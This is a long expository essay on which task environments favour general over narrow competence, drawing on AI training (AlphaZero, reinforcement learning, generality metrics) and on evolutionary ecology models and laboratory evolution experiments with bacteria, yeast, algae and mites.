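# What Task Environments Select for General Rather Than Narrow Competence in Learning Systems

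## What does it mean for an environment to select for general competence?

Some learning systems come to do many things, while others do one thing extremely well. Biologists ask why this happens in animals, computer scientists in programs, and economists in firms and their products. Researchers in all three fields look for much of the answer in the tasks a system faces as it develops.

AlphaZero and language-model agents illustrate the contrast between narrow and general competence. DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a chess program, in 2017. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), it trained for less than 24 hours, on many processors at once, with no human games to copy and no human tuning of chess-specific settings. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none (*Chess as a Testing Grounds for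 the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, 2020). The trained program had no skill outside chess. A language-model agent is a program that learned from huge amounts of text and can choose and carry out actions over many steps. The same agent may repair faulty software and fill in a spreadsheet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found leading general-purpose systems at or above expert level on standardised tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science, though still weak on unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

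DeepMind used AlphaZero's learning method to reach superhuman play at both Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it trained a separate player for each game and scored that player only on the game's result. A fairly general method therefore produced narrow programs. A language model starts from text on nearly every subject and then practises on a large collection of tasks. The difference in tasks is the first explanation to examine for why language models are more general, but this comparison cannot prove it, because the two systems also differ in size and design.

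Selection here means any process in which variants that score better become more common, whether they are animals, programs or products. A specialist does very well on a few tasks or conditions and poorly on the rest, while a generalist does acceptably or well across many. An environment selects for general competence when generalists score better in it than specialists do and the selection process produces generalists.

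### Breadth and generalisation

"General" competence can mean breadth or generalisation. Breadth is competence on many tasks that the system has already encountered, in training or in its evolutionary past, while generalisation is competence on tasks that are new to it. An office assistant that has practised on five hundred programs has breadth, and how well it works in its first hour with a new program shows how well it generalises. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that enough training data can produce skill on a test without any general capacity to reason.

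Breadth across training tasks is much easier to select for than competence on tasks outside the training set. Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) points out that every score in training comes from a specific task, so developers have no principled way to reward a model for doing well on tasks outside the training set. Any ability it has on those tasks must be a by-product of what they did reward. This can happen, since humans can do mathematics even though their ancestors never evolved for it.

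### The same systems, ranked three ways

A list of scores, one per task, can describe a system's competence, and the task distribution gives how often each task occurs. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) formalizes this by defining a model M as a function f that assigns each task t a score between 0 and 1. Tasks occur with probabilities Q, and the model's generality is its expected score under Q, which is its average score weighted by those probabilities.

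The average is one of several possible measures. In the following invented example, three systems are trained on the same three tasks and then tested on a fourth.

| System | Fixing code | Spreadsheets | Web research | Average of the three | Worst of the three | New task: booking travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
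| R | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

P has the highest average score, Q has the highest worst-case score, and R has the highest score on the task that none of them has practised. A process that keeps the system with the highest average keeps P and discards R. The averages also depend on how often each task occurs. If web research made up four fifths of the work and the other two tasks a tenth each, P's average would drop to 0.44 and Q would have the highest average.

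Dhar and colleagues illustrate their definition with robots that play sports. A robot trained for handball and badminton fails at polo, while one optimised for all three sports copes with all three. This is an example of breadth, since polo was one of the second robot's training tasks, and it doesn't show how that robot would do at a fourth sport.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines a version closer to the worst case: the highest score that a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from counting as general, if it moves weight onto a cluster of tasks where the system fails.

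For real models, the choice of summary can matter a great deal. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten areas, including mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage. The plain average was 58%, but combining a series of averages that penalise weak areas more and more heavily gave 24%. The lower figure was mainly due to a score of zero for long-term memory storage. It also partly reflects the method. A single zero would reduce the stricter averages to zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive value, and the final figure depends somewhat on the value chosen.

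### Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, compared two imaginary agents on five tasks. One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and the other gets four perfect scores and a zero. Both average 0.8, but the first seems more general. Measuring how much each agent's scores vary would distinguish the two, but he found this inadequate as a measure of generality because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that does better on easy tasks than on hard ones will have varying scores without being a specialist.

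His own measure starts from difficulty instead. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, plot the share of tasks that an agent solves, ψ(h), against their difficulty h. The area under this curve is the agent's capability:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on how a system's successes are distributed across task difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the success rate at difficulty h, and let Ψ be its integral over h. Then M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh grows as successes shift toward harder tasks. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S.

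Three agents can have the same capability of 5 but differ in generality. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The second solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10, which gives a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. The third fails every task below difficulty 5 and solves every task from 5 to 10, which gives a generality of about 0.14. A system with modest capability can therefore be fully general. For example, a household robot that can do every simple chore but no harder ones would have infinite generality.

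The team applied the measure to results from 48 people and 12 computer systems on letter-series puzzles, which involve continuing or completing a sequence of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed on simple series that followed another pattern. On a different test of small reinforcement-learning problems, the machines as a group were more general than the people. In most of the team's data sets, more capable agents were no less general than weaker ones.

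All of this depends on how one measures difficulty. For 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one measure of difficulty and 0.11 with another. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) plots the same curves and computes difficulty from the test items themselves, so that a test can include problems nobody has yet solved.

The measure also suggests why selection might favour generalists. Suppose, following Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report, that an animal solves every task up to difficulty 10, that success takes effort in proportion to difficulty, and that its lineage can put 10.5 units of effort into improvement. Spreading this effort over all tasks raises the limit to 11 and adds 1 to capability. Concentrating it on a tenth of the tasks raises the limit on those tasks to 17.6 but adds only 0.76 to capability. However, the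 calculation assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and Hernández-Orallo accepts that specialisation is better where a few tasks make up most of life. It also leaves out trade-offs, in which a gain on one task brings a loss on another.

A wide set of tasks does not necessarily select for general competence either. Organisers of AI competitions use wide sets to discourage specialisation, but Hernández-Orallo wrote in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that it was unclear whether the methods with the best results are also the most general.

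### General over which tasks?

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began to publish in the 1990s, establish that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they have not seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example with eight equally likely states of the world, where any algorithm's expected error is one half, the same as a coin toss. One learner can outperform another only by being better suited to the problems that actually come up, so generality is always relative to a task distribution. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) stresses that the theorems do not claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world.

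Real problems are very probably not typical of those in Wolpert's average. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, observe that nearly all the problems in that average are patternless noise, whereas real data contain enough regularity that a short program can describe much of them. They rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, gave them to neural networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that the networks would do better than chance on new cases. Neural networks seem to be biased towards simple patterns, and real problems in many fields contain such patterns, so one learner could do well on a great many of the tasks people care about.

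Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even human intelligence is not general. They say that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people do not notice how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is poor at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

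That answer seems right, and it means that humans are not an absolute standard of generality. We can still compare how general different systems are. A chess grandmaster can also read a contract, learn to drive and comfort a child, and AlphaZero can do none of this. The grandmaster can do far more of the tasks that people meet, and something in the history of each system produced that difference. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves describe humans as capable of "accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things". They propose replacing generality as a goal with speed at learning new tasks, which is close to what others call generalisation.

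### Three processes that select

Current AI models contain a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Gradient training runs a model on an example, measures the error, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this process an enormous number of times. Language models are first trained this way to predict the next word in text.

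Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a score in place of a known right answer. Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a cycle in which a language model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes successful strategies more likely. The training environment is the simulated setting for these attempts, with its own rules, tools and scoring. It may be a code repository with a failing test to fix, or a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region. Some widely used algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts get the same score, because they all pass or all fail, the comparison gives the algorithm nothing to learn from and the task exerts no selection.

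Natural selection and markets have the same basic parts. Goldfeder and colleagues, for instance, treat competition between firms as selection because firms that perform below some threshold disappear.

| Process | What varies | What counts as the score | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits within a population | Surviving offspring | Genes and, in some species, learned habits |
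| Training by reward | Attempts by one model at a task | The grader's mark | The adjusted weights |
| Market competition | Firms and their products | Sales less costs | Designs, know-how and capital, some of which rivals can copy |

An animal uses the same body and brain in every situation, so all its skills have to fit inside them. A customer can buy ten specialised products and switch between them, so a market can cover a wide range of tasks without containing a single general product. A single AI model can resemble that market internally if it has learned a conditional policy, meaning separate specialised behaviours and a switch that picks one to suit the situation. Evolution and training also search differently, because mutations arise regardless of whether they help, while a gradient points towards improvement. Following the gradient makes training far quicker than evolution, but it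 also makes training pursue whichever improvement is nearest.

### The best solution and the one that training reaches

A training environment may never produce a general system, even if such a system would get the highest score in it. Ngo therefore asks how far general systems outperform narrow ones in a given environment, and how straightforward the path to a general system is. He pictures the possible settings of a model's weights as a landscape where height represents error and training moves downhill in small steps. General competence may be the lowest point, but training can end in a shallower valley of narrow tricks if one lies closer to the start.

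A model that practises on a fixed list of ten thousand sums could get full marks by memorising the answers or by learning to add. If it memorises them first, every attempt passes, so the score no longer pushes it towards learning to add. A steady supply of new sums would change this, because memorised answers don't help with them.

Ngo thought the record of AI up to 2020 gave reason for caution. Researchers had expected chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft to demand general intelligence, but programs mastered each with skills that were useless elsewhere. He called the view that many environments lead readily to general intelligence the "easy paths hypothesis", and the view that few do the "hard paths hypothesis". According to a newsletter summary posted beneath his essay, the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if a general intelligence would get the best score in most environments.

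## When does evolutionary theory predict generalists?

Nearly every species lives in varying conditions, such as changing seasons, unreliable food and uneven ground moisture. Specialists are common, even though a species that could cope with all these conditions should displace those that cope with only some. The ecologist Richard Levins took up this puzzle in the 1960s. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020), he reasoned that adapting to several conditions must have some disadvantage, and he built models to find out when it outweighs the benefit. The models deal with the range of conditions a species can cope with, not with generalisation.

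### Levins's fitness sets

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, plotted fitness (reproductive success) in condition A against fitness in condition B. Each possible kind of organism is a point on the graph, and together the points form the "fitness set". The outer edge of the set is the trade-off curve, along which an organism can gain in one condition only by losing in the other.

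If conditions A and B are similar enough for one individual to tolerate both, the edge bulges outwards and an intermediate type does fairly well in each. If they are very different, the edge curves inwards and the intermediate type does badly in both.

In a hypothetical example, an A-specialist scores 1.0 in condition A and 0.2 in B, a B-specialist scores the reverse, and a generalist scores 0.7 in both. A population split evenly between the two specialists would average 0.6 in either condition. The generalist scores higher than that, so the trade-off is mild. If the generalist scored 0.5, the trade-off would be severe. These scores are relative, so a population that scores 0.7 is not necessarily shrinking.

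Levins also distinguished environments by their "grain". In a fine-grained environment, an individual meets all the conditions during its life, like a bird that feeds in many kinds of bush. In a coarse-grained one, an individual spends its life in a single condition, though its offspring may face another.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

If condition A makes up a share p of the cases an individual meets, and the individual's successes add up, as meals do, the A-specialist averages 1.0 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.8p. This exceeds the generalist's 0.7 when p is above 62.5%. The same average applies when individuals are scattered across both conditions and all their offspring compete in one pool.

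The result changes if whole generations alternate between A and B, because offspring numbers multiply across generations. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank, 2011) compares an individual that has two offspring, each of which has two more, with an individual that has three offspring, each of which has one. Both lines have an arithmetic mean of two offspring per generation, but the steady line ends with four grandchildren and the variable line with three. The geometric mean, which is the constant rate that would give the same final total, is 2 for the steady line and √3, or about 1.73, for the variable line.

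The A-specialist's geometric mean is 1.0^p × 0.2^(1 − p), which exceeds 0.7 only when A makes up more than about 78% of generations. At 70%, the specialist has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.76 against 0.70. But over ten generations, seven in A and three in B, the specialist's line multiplies by 0.2³, or 0.008, while the generalist's multiplies by 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, so the generalist ends up with about three and a half times as many descendants. When A's share is between 62.5% and 78%, the generalist therefore does better only if the variation is between generations.

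Biologists call this bet-hedging. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, define it as a strategy that raises the geometric mean but lowers the arithmetic mean.

Levins did not want to rest his conclusion on one model, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", so he tried a second in which an organism divides a fixed total of fitness among many conditions. An individual that meets all the conditions does best to put everything into the most common one, but when conditions vary over time, the best division is in proportion to how often each occurs. A third model, with explicit genes, gave similar results. Levins concluded that uncertainty broadens niches, whereas a diverse but predictable environment produces specialists.

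Some successes multiply even within a single lifetime. An animal has to survive both summer and winter, so a good summer cannot make up for a fatal winter. In *Generalists versus specialists in fluctuating environments*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2020) found that generalist individuals have the advantage in such cases. If the scores in the example were chances of surviving each season, the 78% threshold would apply within one lifetime.

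### When relatives share a bad year

Frank warns that the geometric-mean rule "misleads as often as it helps". One reason is that variation harms a lineage most when all its members suffer together. For small fluctuations around an average near one, he gives the long-run success of a type as roughly

μ − ρσ²/2

where μ is the average success of its individuals, σ² is the variance of their success and ρ is how closely the fortunes of individuals of that type are correlated. If every individual meets the same condition, ρ is 1 and the geometric mean decides. If each meets its own condition independently in a large population, ρ is close to zero and the arithmetic mean decides.

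Many real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that in every generation a fifth of individuals live in the opposite condition to everyone else. The A-specialist then needs A to make up about 67% of all cases, which is between the two earlier thresholds.

A lineage can also lower the correlation by producing both kinds of specialist, which helps when the trade-off is severe. If generations alternate evenly, a half-and-half mix of specialists scores 0.6 every generation and beats a generalist that scores only 0.5. In the two-condition models that Haaland and colleagues discuss, a fixed generalist never outperforms such a mix. That can't hold for every trade-off, because a generalist that scores 0.7 would beat the 0.6 mix. In the example, mixing matters only near the upper threshold, where the best mix overtakes the generalist at about 77% instead of 78%.

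Spreading risk can justify using a habitat in which the lineage would eventually die out. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025) revisits a case in which a risky habitat multiplies a population by 1.2 in two thirds of years and by 0.7 in the rest, while a safe habitat always multiplies it by 0.98. The geometric mean growth rate is highest with about four fifths of the offspring in the risky habitat and the rest in the safe one. But, as the title indicates, the strategy with the highest geometric mean does not necessarily give the lineage the best chance of long-term survival.

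McEnany and Good (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*. They simulated large populations, such as those of microbes, in which many beneficial mutations compete at the same time. Some mutations helped equally in two alternating conditions, and others helped more in one than in the other. The uneven mutations could be 10 to 100 times more likely to take over than even ones with the same geometric mean fitness. A lineage that gains an uneven mutation at the start of a favourable period grows quickly, so it acquires its next beneficial mutation sooner and keeps its lead after conditions change. The effect disappears when conditions switch too fast for this lead to build up.

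This limits the geometric-mean rule more than it limits the case for generalists. The successful lineages in those simulations tended to collect mutations suited to each condition in turn, so a lineage can accumulate specialised mutations without producing a specialised organism.

### Sensing the condition and matching it

Plasticity can also make an organism a generalist. A plastic organism senses which condition it is in and changes its behaviour or body to match, much like a conditional policy in an AI model. Learning is one form of plasticity.

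Suppose a plastic type in the example can behave like either specialist but always loses 0.1 to sensing. It scores 0.9 when its cue is right and 0.1 when the cue is wrong. If the cue is right a share r of the time, and the variation averages out within a lifetime, the plastic type scores 0.1 + 0.8r. It beats the fixed generalist only if r is above 75%.

The plastic generalist also has to beat the A-specialist, which in effect guesses "A" every time and has no fitness penalty. This requires the cue's accuracy to exceed A's share of cases by 12.5 percentage points. If A makes up 70% of cases, the cue must be right 82.5% of the time. Once A makes up more than 87.5%, even a perfect cue can't make up for the penalty of using it. Plasticity therefore has the greatest advantage where conditions are mixed and easy to tell apart.

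When whole generations alternate between environments, the plastic type needs a more accurate cue if its members all make the same mistakes. If one signal, such as a warm spell in midwinter, misleads an entire generation, the cue must be right about 89% of the time for the plastic type to beat the generalist. If individuals make their mistakes independently, 75% is again enough, because a similar share of the lineage gets it right in every generation.

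### Local competition and migration

So far we have assumed that all offspring compete in one pool. In Howard Levene's 1953 model, offspring scatter across habitats and compete only with others in the same habitat. Each habitat supports a fixed number of adults.

Suppose that 70% of the places are in habitat A, and that A-specialists fill both habitats. A B-specialist would average 0.44 across all the places, against the A-specialist's 0.76, so it would die out if all the young competed in a single pool. But it spreads under local competition, because its young do a fifth as well as their rivals in A and five times as well in B, where the rivals score only 0.2. Each B-specialist leaves 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 5, or 1.64, descendants on average, while the common type leaves about one. A rare A-specialist would have a similar advantage among B-specialists, so both types persist.

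*The Ecological Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the advantage of rarity with a class of students who can choose pizza or broccoli. They all choose pizza, so each gets less of it. A student willing to eat broccoli would have plenty.

Frank explains why separate habitats matter. Rare types have some advantage even when all types compete in one pool, but large fluctuations over time eventually drive one type out. With many habitats that vary independently, the fluctuations largely cancel out, and the advantage of rarity can preserve both types.

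Whether a generalist can displace the two specialists depends on how many of their young move between habitats. Suppose habitats A and B are the same size and the generalist scores 0.7. If the young scatter at random, the specialists average 0.6 in each habitat and the generalist replaces them. If most young stay where they were born, each specialist dominates its own habitat and a generalist faces rivals that score close to 1.0. With these scores, the specialists coexist and keep the generalist out unless more than about 34% of the young move to the other habitat in each generation, even though the trade-off is mild.

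In more general models, this effect has the same direction. *Dynamics of Adaptation in Spatially Heterogeneous Metapopulations* (Papaïx, David and colleagues, 2013) extended Levene's model to networks of patches with any pattern of movement between them. Specialisation was easier where patches of the same habitat lay close together, because young that left their patch were then more likely to land in the same kind of habitat. The paper also reviews earlier models in which movement favours generalists, while clearly different habitats in balanced proportions favour specialists. A large bird survey cited in the paper found specialists mostly in less fragmented and less disturbed landscapes, which is consistent with these models, though disturbance could also reduce specialists for other reasons.

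### Specialists without a trade-off

All these calculations assume that a generalist's breadth directly reduces its performance. Biologists have often looked for this effect and not found it, so some have asked whether specialists could outcompete generalists even without it.

In 1996 the evolutionary biologist Michael Whitlock argued that specialists can outcompete generalists because they adapt faster. A new mutation that improves performance in condition A by 1% gives the full benefit to a specialist that lives only in A, but an average benefit of about 0.5% to a generalist that meets A half the time. A new beneficial mutation's chance of spreading through a large population is roughly twice its benefit, so this one is about half as likely to spread among the generalists. The difference matters most in an arms race, where a parasite or predator that adapts slowly falls behind as its host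 or prey keeps evolving new defences.

Generalists may have larger populations, which produce more mutations. Visher and Boots note that if population size grows in proportion to breadth, the extra mutations can make up for the lower chance of keeping each one. Even then, a mutation takes longer to spread through a larger population. The argument is also about mutations that spread to every member of a population, but a trait can matter long before that. *Does a plant‐eating insect's diet govern the evolution of insecticide resistance?* notes that farm pests can become a problem when only some of them carry resistance.

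Abilities that a population seldom uses also tend to decay. Suppose a mutation halves the generalist's score in B, from 0.7 to 0.35. If B makes up half of the generalist's life, its average score falls by 25% and selection quickly removes the mutation. If B makes up 5%, the average falls by only 2.5%. Selection would then have almost no effect on many harmful mutations with smaller effects, so they could accumulate. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* (Draghi, 2021) reports that earlier models predicted specialisation by this route only when the second habitat was very rare or unproductive, and specialisation through faster adaptation only under a strong and continuous arms race.

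Draghi then showed that specialists could evolve under less extreme conditions. He simulated populations of 10,000 organisms, each with 100 genes for performance in a common habitat and 100 others for a rare one, which they encountered 25% of the time. No gene affected both, so there was no trade-off. The organisms could evolve to reject the rare habitat and keep searching, but each rejection carried a 25% risk of death.

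Performance in the common habitat improved faster because selection on it was stronger. Once it reached about 1.44 times performance in the rare habitat, rejecting the rare habitat became advantageous despite the risk. Organisms that rejected it were no longer selected for their ability to live there, so that ability stagnated or declined. All 400 simulated populations became specialists without recombination (the shuffling of genes between parents), compared with 204 of 400 with free recombination. Recombination made specialization less common because improvements for the rare habitat no longer had to compete with lineages that carried improvements for the common one.

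In Draghi's model, a generalist that performed perfectly in both habitats would have outcompeted every specialist, and no trade-off prevented one from evolving. Yet many populations never evolved into such generalists, and all those that were specialised halfway through the 400,000 generations were still specialised at the end. Ngo's distinction between the best solution and the one that training reaches therefore also applies to evolution. However, Draghi's result depends on one habitat being rarer than the other, and crowding in the common habitat made specialisation less likely.

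### Mediocre generalists in pathogens

Many viruses and other pathogens have narrow host ranges, even though infecting more species would give them more available hosts. The usual explanation is that a generalist does worse on each host than a specialist would.

In models reviewed by Visher and Boots, specialists evolve when a generalist's fitness on each host is less than half that of the host's specialist. This agrees with Levins's graph. If each specialist has a fitness of 1.0 on its own host and zero on the other, an even mix of specialists averages 0.5, which a generalist has to beat. Frequent transmission between host species favours generalists even when breadth reduces fitness, just as migration between habitats does. A host species without a specialist pathogen can also favour generalists, but probably only until a specialist evolves.

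Direct evidence for the cost is mixed. Across studies, viruses that do better on one host sometimes do worse on another, sometimes better, and sometimes no differently. Visher and Boots suggest that some costs may go undetected because laboratory conditions are too favorable. A poorly adapted organism may also improve on several hosts at once and face a trade-off only later. In one set of experiments on bacteria, generalists kept pace with specialists at first and then fell behind.

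Visher and Boots think hidden trade-offs are only part of the explanation. Generalists could be mediocre because abilities they rarely use decay, even if no single gene helps on one host and harms on another. There may also be more genetic routes to a good specialist than to a generalist that loses no performance on any host, which would leave specialist populations with more variation for later adaptation. Over much longer periods, generalists may have the advantage, since specialist lineages seem to go extinct more often. Current models do not show which of these processes matters most, partly because models of mutation usually leave out ecology, while those that include ecology usually simplify the genetics.

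The table gives the predictions for each set of conditions. The figures apply only to the scores in the example, but the directions of the predictions apply more generally.

| Conditions | Prediction | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Successes add up within a lifetime, or across space with one pool of competitors | A specialist wins once its condition is common enough | A-specialist wins above 62.5% A |
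| Whole generations alternate, mild trade-off | A generalist wins over a wider range | A-specialist needs about 78% A to beat the generalist |
| Whole generations alternate, severe trade-off | A lineage that produces both specialists wins | With even alternation, the mix scores 0.6 and the generalist 0.5 |
| Sensing is cheap and cues are reliable | A plastic type wins | Cue must be right more than 75% of the time to beat the generalist, and exceed the share of A by 12.5 points to beat the A-specialist |
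| Separate competition in two equal habitats, little migration | Two specialists coexist | Fewer than about 34% of young change habitat |
| Separate competition in two equal habitats, much migration | A generalist replaces the specialists | More than about 34% of young change habitat |
| Arms race with a host or prey | Specialists can win without a trade-off | Meeting A half the time halves the benefit of an improvement in A |
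| One condition is rare | Ability in that condition can decay | Halving the score in B costs 2.5% if B makes up 5% of life |

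## What happens when organisms are evolved in varying conditions?

Biologists can test these theories by letting fast-breeding organisms evolve in the laboratory. They keep some populations in constant conditions and others in changing ones, then compare them with their ancestors. They usually compare microbes by growing two types together and seeing which multiplies faster. A relative fitness of 1.10 means the evolved type grows about 10% faster than its competitor.

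Rees Kassen's 2002 review of the early experiments, *The experimental evolution of specialists, generalists, and the maintenance of diversity*, found that organisms tended to evolve into specialists in constant conditions and generalists in varying ones. Later results have mostly been similar, though with many exceptions.

### Bacteria at different temperatures, algae in light and dark

*An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation* (Bennett and Lenski, 2007) compared lines of the gut bacterium *E. coli* descended from one ancestor. Six lines had spent 2,000 generations at each of three constant temperatures, 32°C, 37°C and 42°C, and another six had switched daily between 32°C and 42°C. At 40°C, average fitness relative to the ancestor was 1.115 for the lines from 42°C, 1.083 for the alternating lines and 0.917 for the lines from 32°C. At 20°C the order was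 reversed, with 1.037 for the lines from 32°C, 1.014 for the alternating lines and 0.990 for the lines from 42°C. The alternating lines came second in both tests, as expected of generalists, although the differences at 20°C were within the margins of error.

Bennett and Lenski then kept all 24 lines at 20°C for another 2,000 generations. Average fitness rose by 0.118 at 20°C and fell by 0.094 at 40°C. However, only 15 lines lost a significant amount of fitness at 40°C. Eight showed no clear change, and one gained 0.122, which held up in a repeat test with twice as many measurements. Across the lines, there was almost no correlation (0.006) between the gain at 20°C and the loss at 40°C.

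In 1997, Xavier Reboud and Graham Bell reported similar work on *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that can live by photosynthesis in the light or on dissolved food in the dark. Alternating between light and dark favoured generalists, as the theory predicted. A constant environment affected this alga more uniformly than it had affected the bacteria. In *The incidental response to uniform natural selection*, all 240 lines kept in the dark adapted to it, and after several hundred generations all of them grew less well in the light.

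### Yeast that beat the specialists

In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) exposed brewer's yeast to salt or copper for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Some of the 448 lineages received a constant dose of 0%, 40% or 80% of the amount that would kill the ancestor. Others switched every day between two doses, such as 0% and 80%.

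To measure how much performance lineages lost by becoming broader, the team plotted each lineage's fitness gain without stress against its gain at the 80% dose. They then drew a straight line between the average results of the specialists from each constant condition. Lineages below this line had lost performance in exchange for breadth, while those above it had done better than a simple compromise between the specialists.

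| Lineages from varying conditions | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line (a cost) | 58 of 105 (55%) | 46 of 88 (52%) |
| No clear difference | 30 of 105 (29%) | 34 of 88 (39%) |
| Above the line (a gain) | 17 of 105 (16%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |

Most lineages therefore gave up some performance in exchange for breadth, but about one in eight did better than the line, and some outcompeted specialists in the specialists' own conditions. The line joins averages, so these lineages beat typical specialists but not necessarily the best ones.

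The copper results also show that lineages from varying conditions can fall below the line without a trade-off. About half of them did, even though yeast that adapted to constant copper did not, on average, get worse in copper-free medium. Fasanello and colleagues think the lineages below the line were probably adapting more slowly and had not caught up after 500 generations, which would fit Whitlock's argument that specialists adapt faster.

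Changing conditions could lead to better solutions than constant ones by helping a population escape a narrow fitness peak. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that a population in a constant environment can get stuck on such a peak, where every available mutation makes it worse even though a combination of several would make it better. When conditions change, some of the harmful mutations become useful, which gives the population a way off the peak. The invented example below shows how this could work, with the geometric mean in the last column.

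| Type | Fitness without salt | Fitness with salt | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One mutation | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Two mutations | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Three mutations | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Without salt, selection removes the first mutation. In constant salt, the first mutation spreads but selection removes the second. When the two conditions alternate, each mutation raises geometric mean fitness, so the population can reach the type with three mutations, which is best in both conditions. Varying conditions would then help close the gap that Ngo described between the best solution and the one that training reaches.

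The team did not test this explanation. Mutations that help in both conditions may instead be rare, so that only a few lineages happen to acquire one. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to add the successful lineages' mutations to the ancestor one at a time and measure each one's effect in both conditions.

### Regular and random temperature changes

*Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* (Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the pattern of change matters. The team moved 24 populations of *E. coli* back and forth between 15°C and 43°C, both stressful for a bacterium that grows best at 37°C. In eight populations the temperature changed at random times. In the other 16 it changed whenever the culture reached a set density, with eight on a fast cycle and eight on a slow one. The team tested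 one strain from each population and called it a generalist if its growth rate had risen significantly at both temperatures.

The regular cycles produced more generalists than the random changes did, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.054). The fast and slow cycles did not differ significantly. Lambros and colleagues also concluded that random changes favoured specialists, but the difference in the number of specialists was not significant in their test (p = 0.67).

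The regimes also differed in how much growth they required. On the regular cycles, a population had to grow to the set density at one temperature before it moved to the other, whereas in the random regime it only had to survive until the next change. The regular cycles may have produced more generalists because they selected more strongly for growth at both temperatures.

Two strains from the slow cycle had adapted to the order of the temperatures. At 15°C, they grew worse than their ancestors if they had already been living at that temperature, but as well or better if they had just come from 43°C. Such a strain copes with the cycle it evolved in but could do badly if the same two temperatures came in a different pattern.

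### Populations that died out or did not adapt

The wheat curl mite is a crop pest that also lives on wild grasses. In *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist in a seasonal source*, Laska, Magalhães and colleagues (2021) moved 30 populations of these mites between wheat and a wild grass called smooth brome every three generations. No generalists evolved, and all 30 populations died out within 22 generations. Their median survival was 7.5 generations, compared with 4.5 for 33 populations kept on brome alone. None of the ten populations kept on wheat died out during the 39-generation experiment.

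The mites failed because they did too badly on brome. In a separate test, their numbers on it held roughly steady for two or three generations and were shrinking by the fourth. A lack of genetic variety probably wasn't the cause, because the team had combined mites from 26 populations collected at nine places in Poland. Models such as Levins's compare the relative success of different types, so they can predict that a generalist would win even if the population would die out before one evolved.

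In the field, this kind of mite appeared on brome only when there was no wheat. Laska and colleagues estimate that about 5.6 generations pass between wheat crops, roughly as long as the mites can last on brome. The mites can therefore remain specialists in a seasonal environment by using a poor host as a temporary refuge.

Populations can also survive varying conditions without becoming generalists. Laska and colleagues cite several experiments in which populations showed no sign of adapting to a changing environment. In other experiments, populations under the same changing conditions diverged from one another, or one population kept several distinct types. Fasanello and colleagues also mention populations that responded to constant conditions but not to varying ones.

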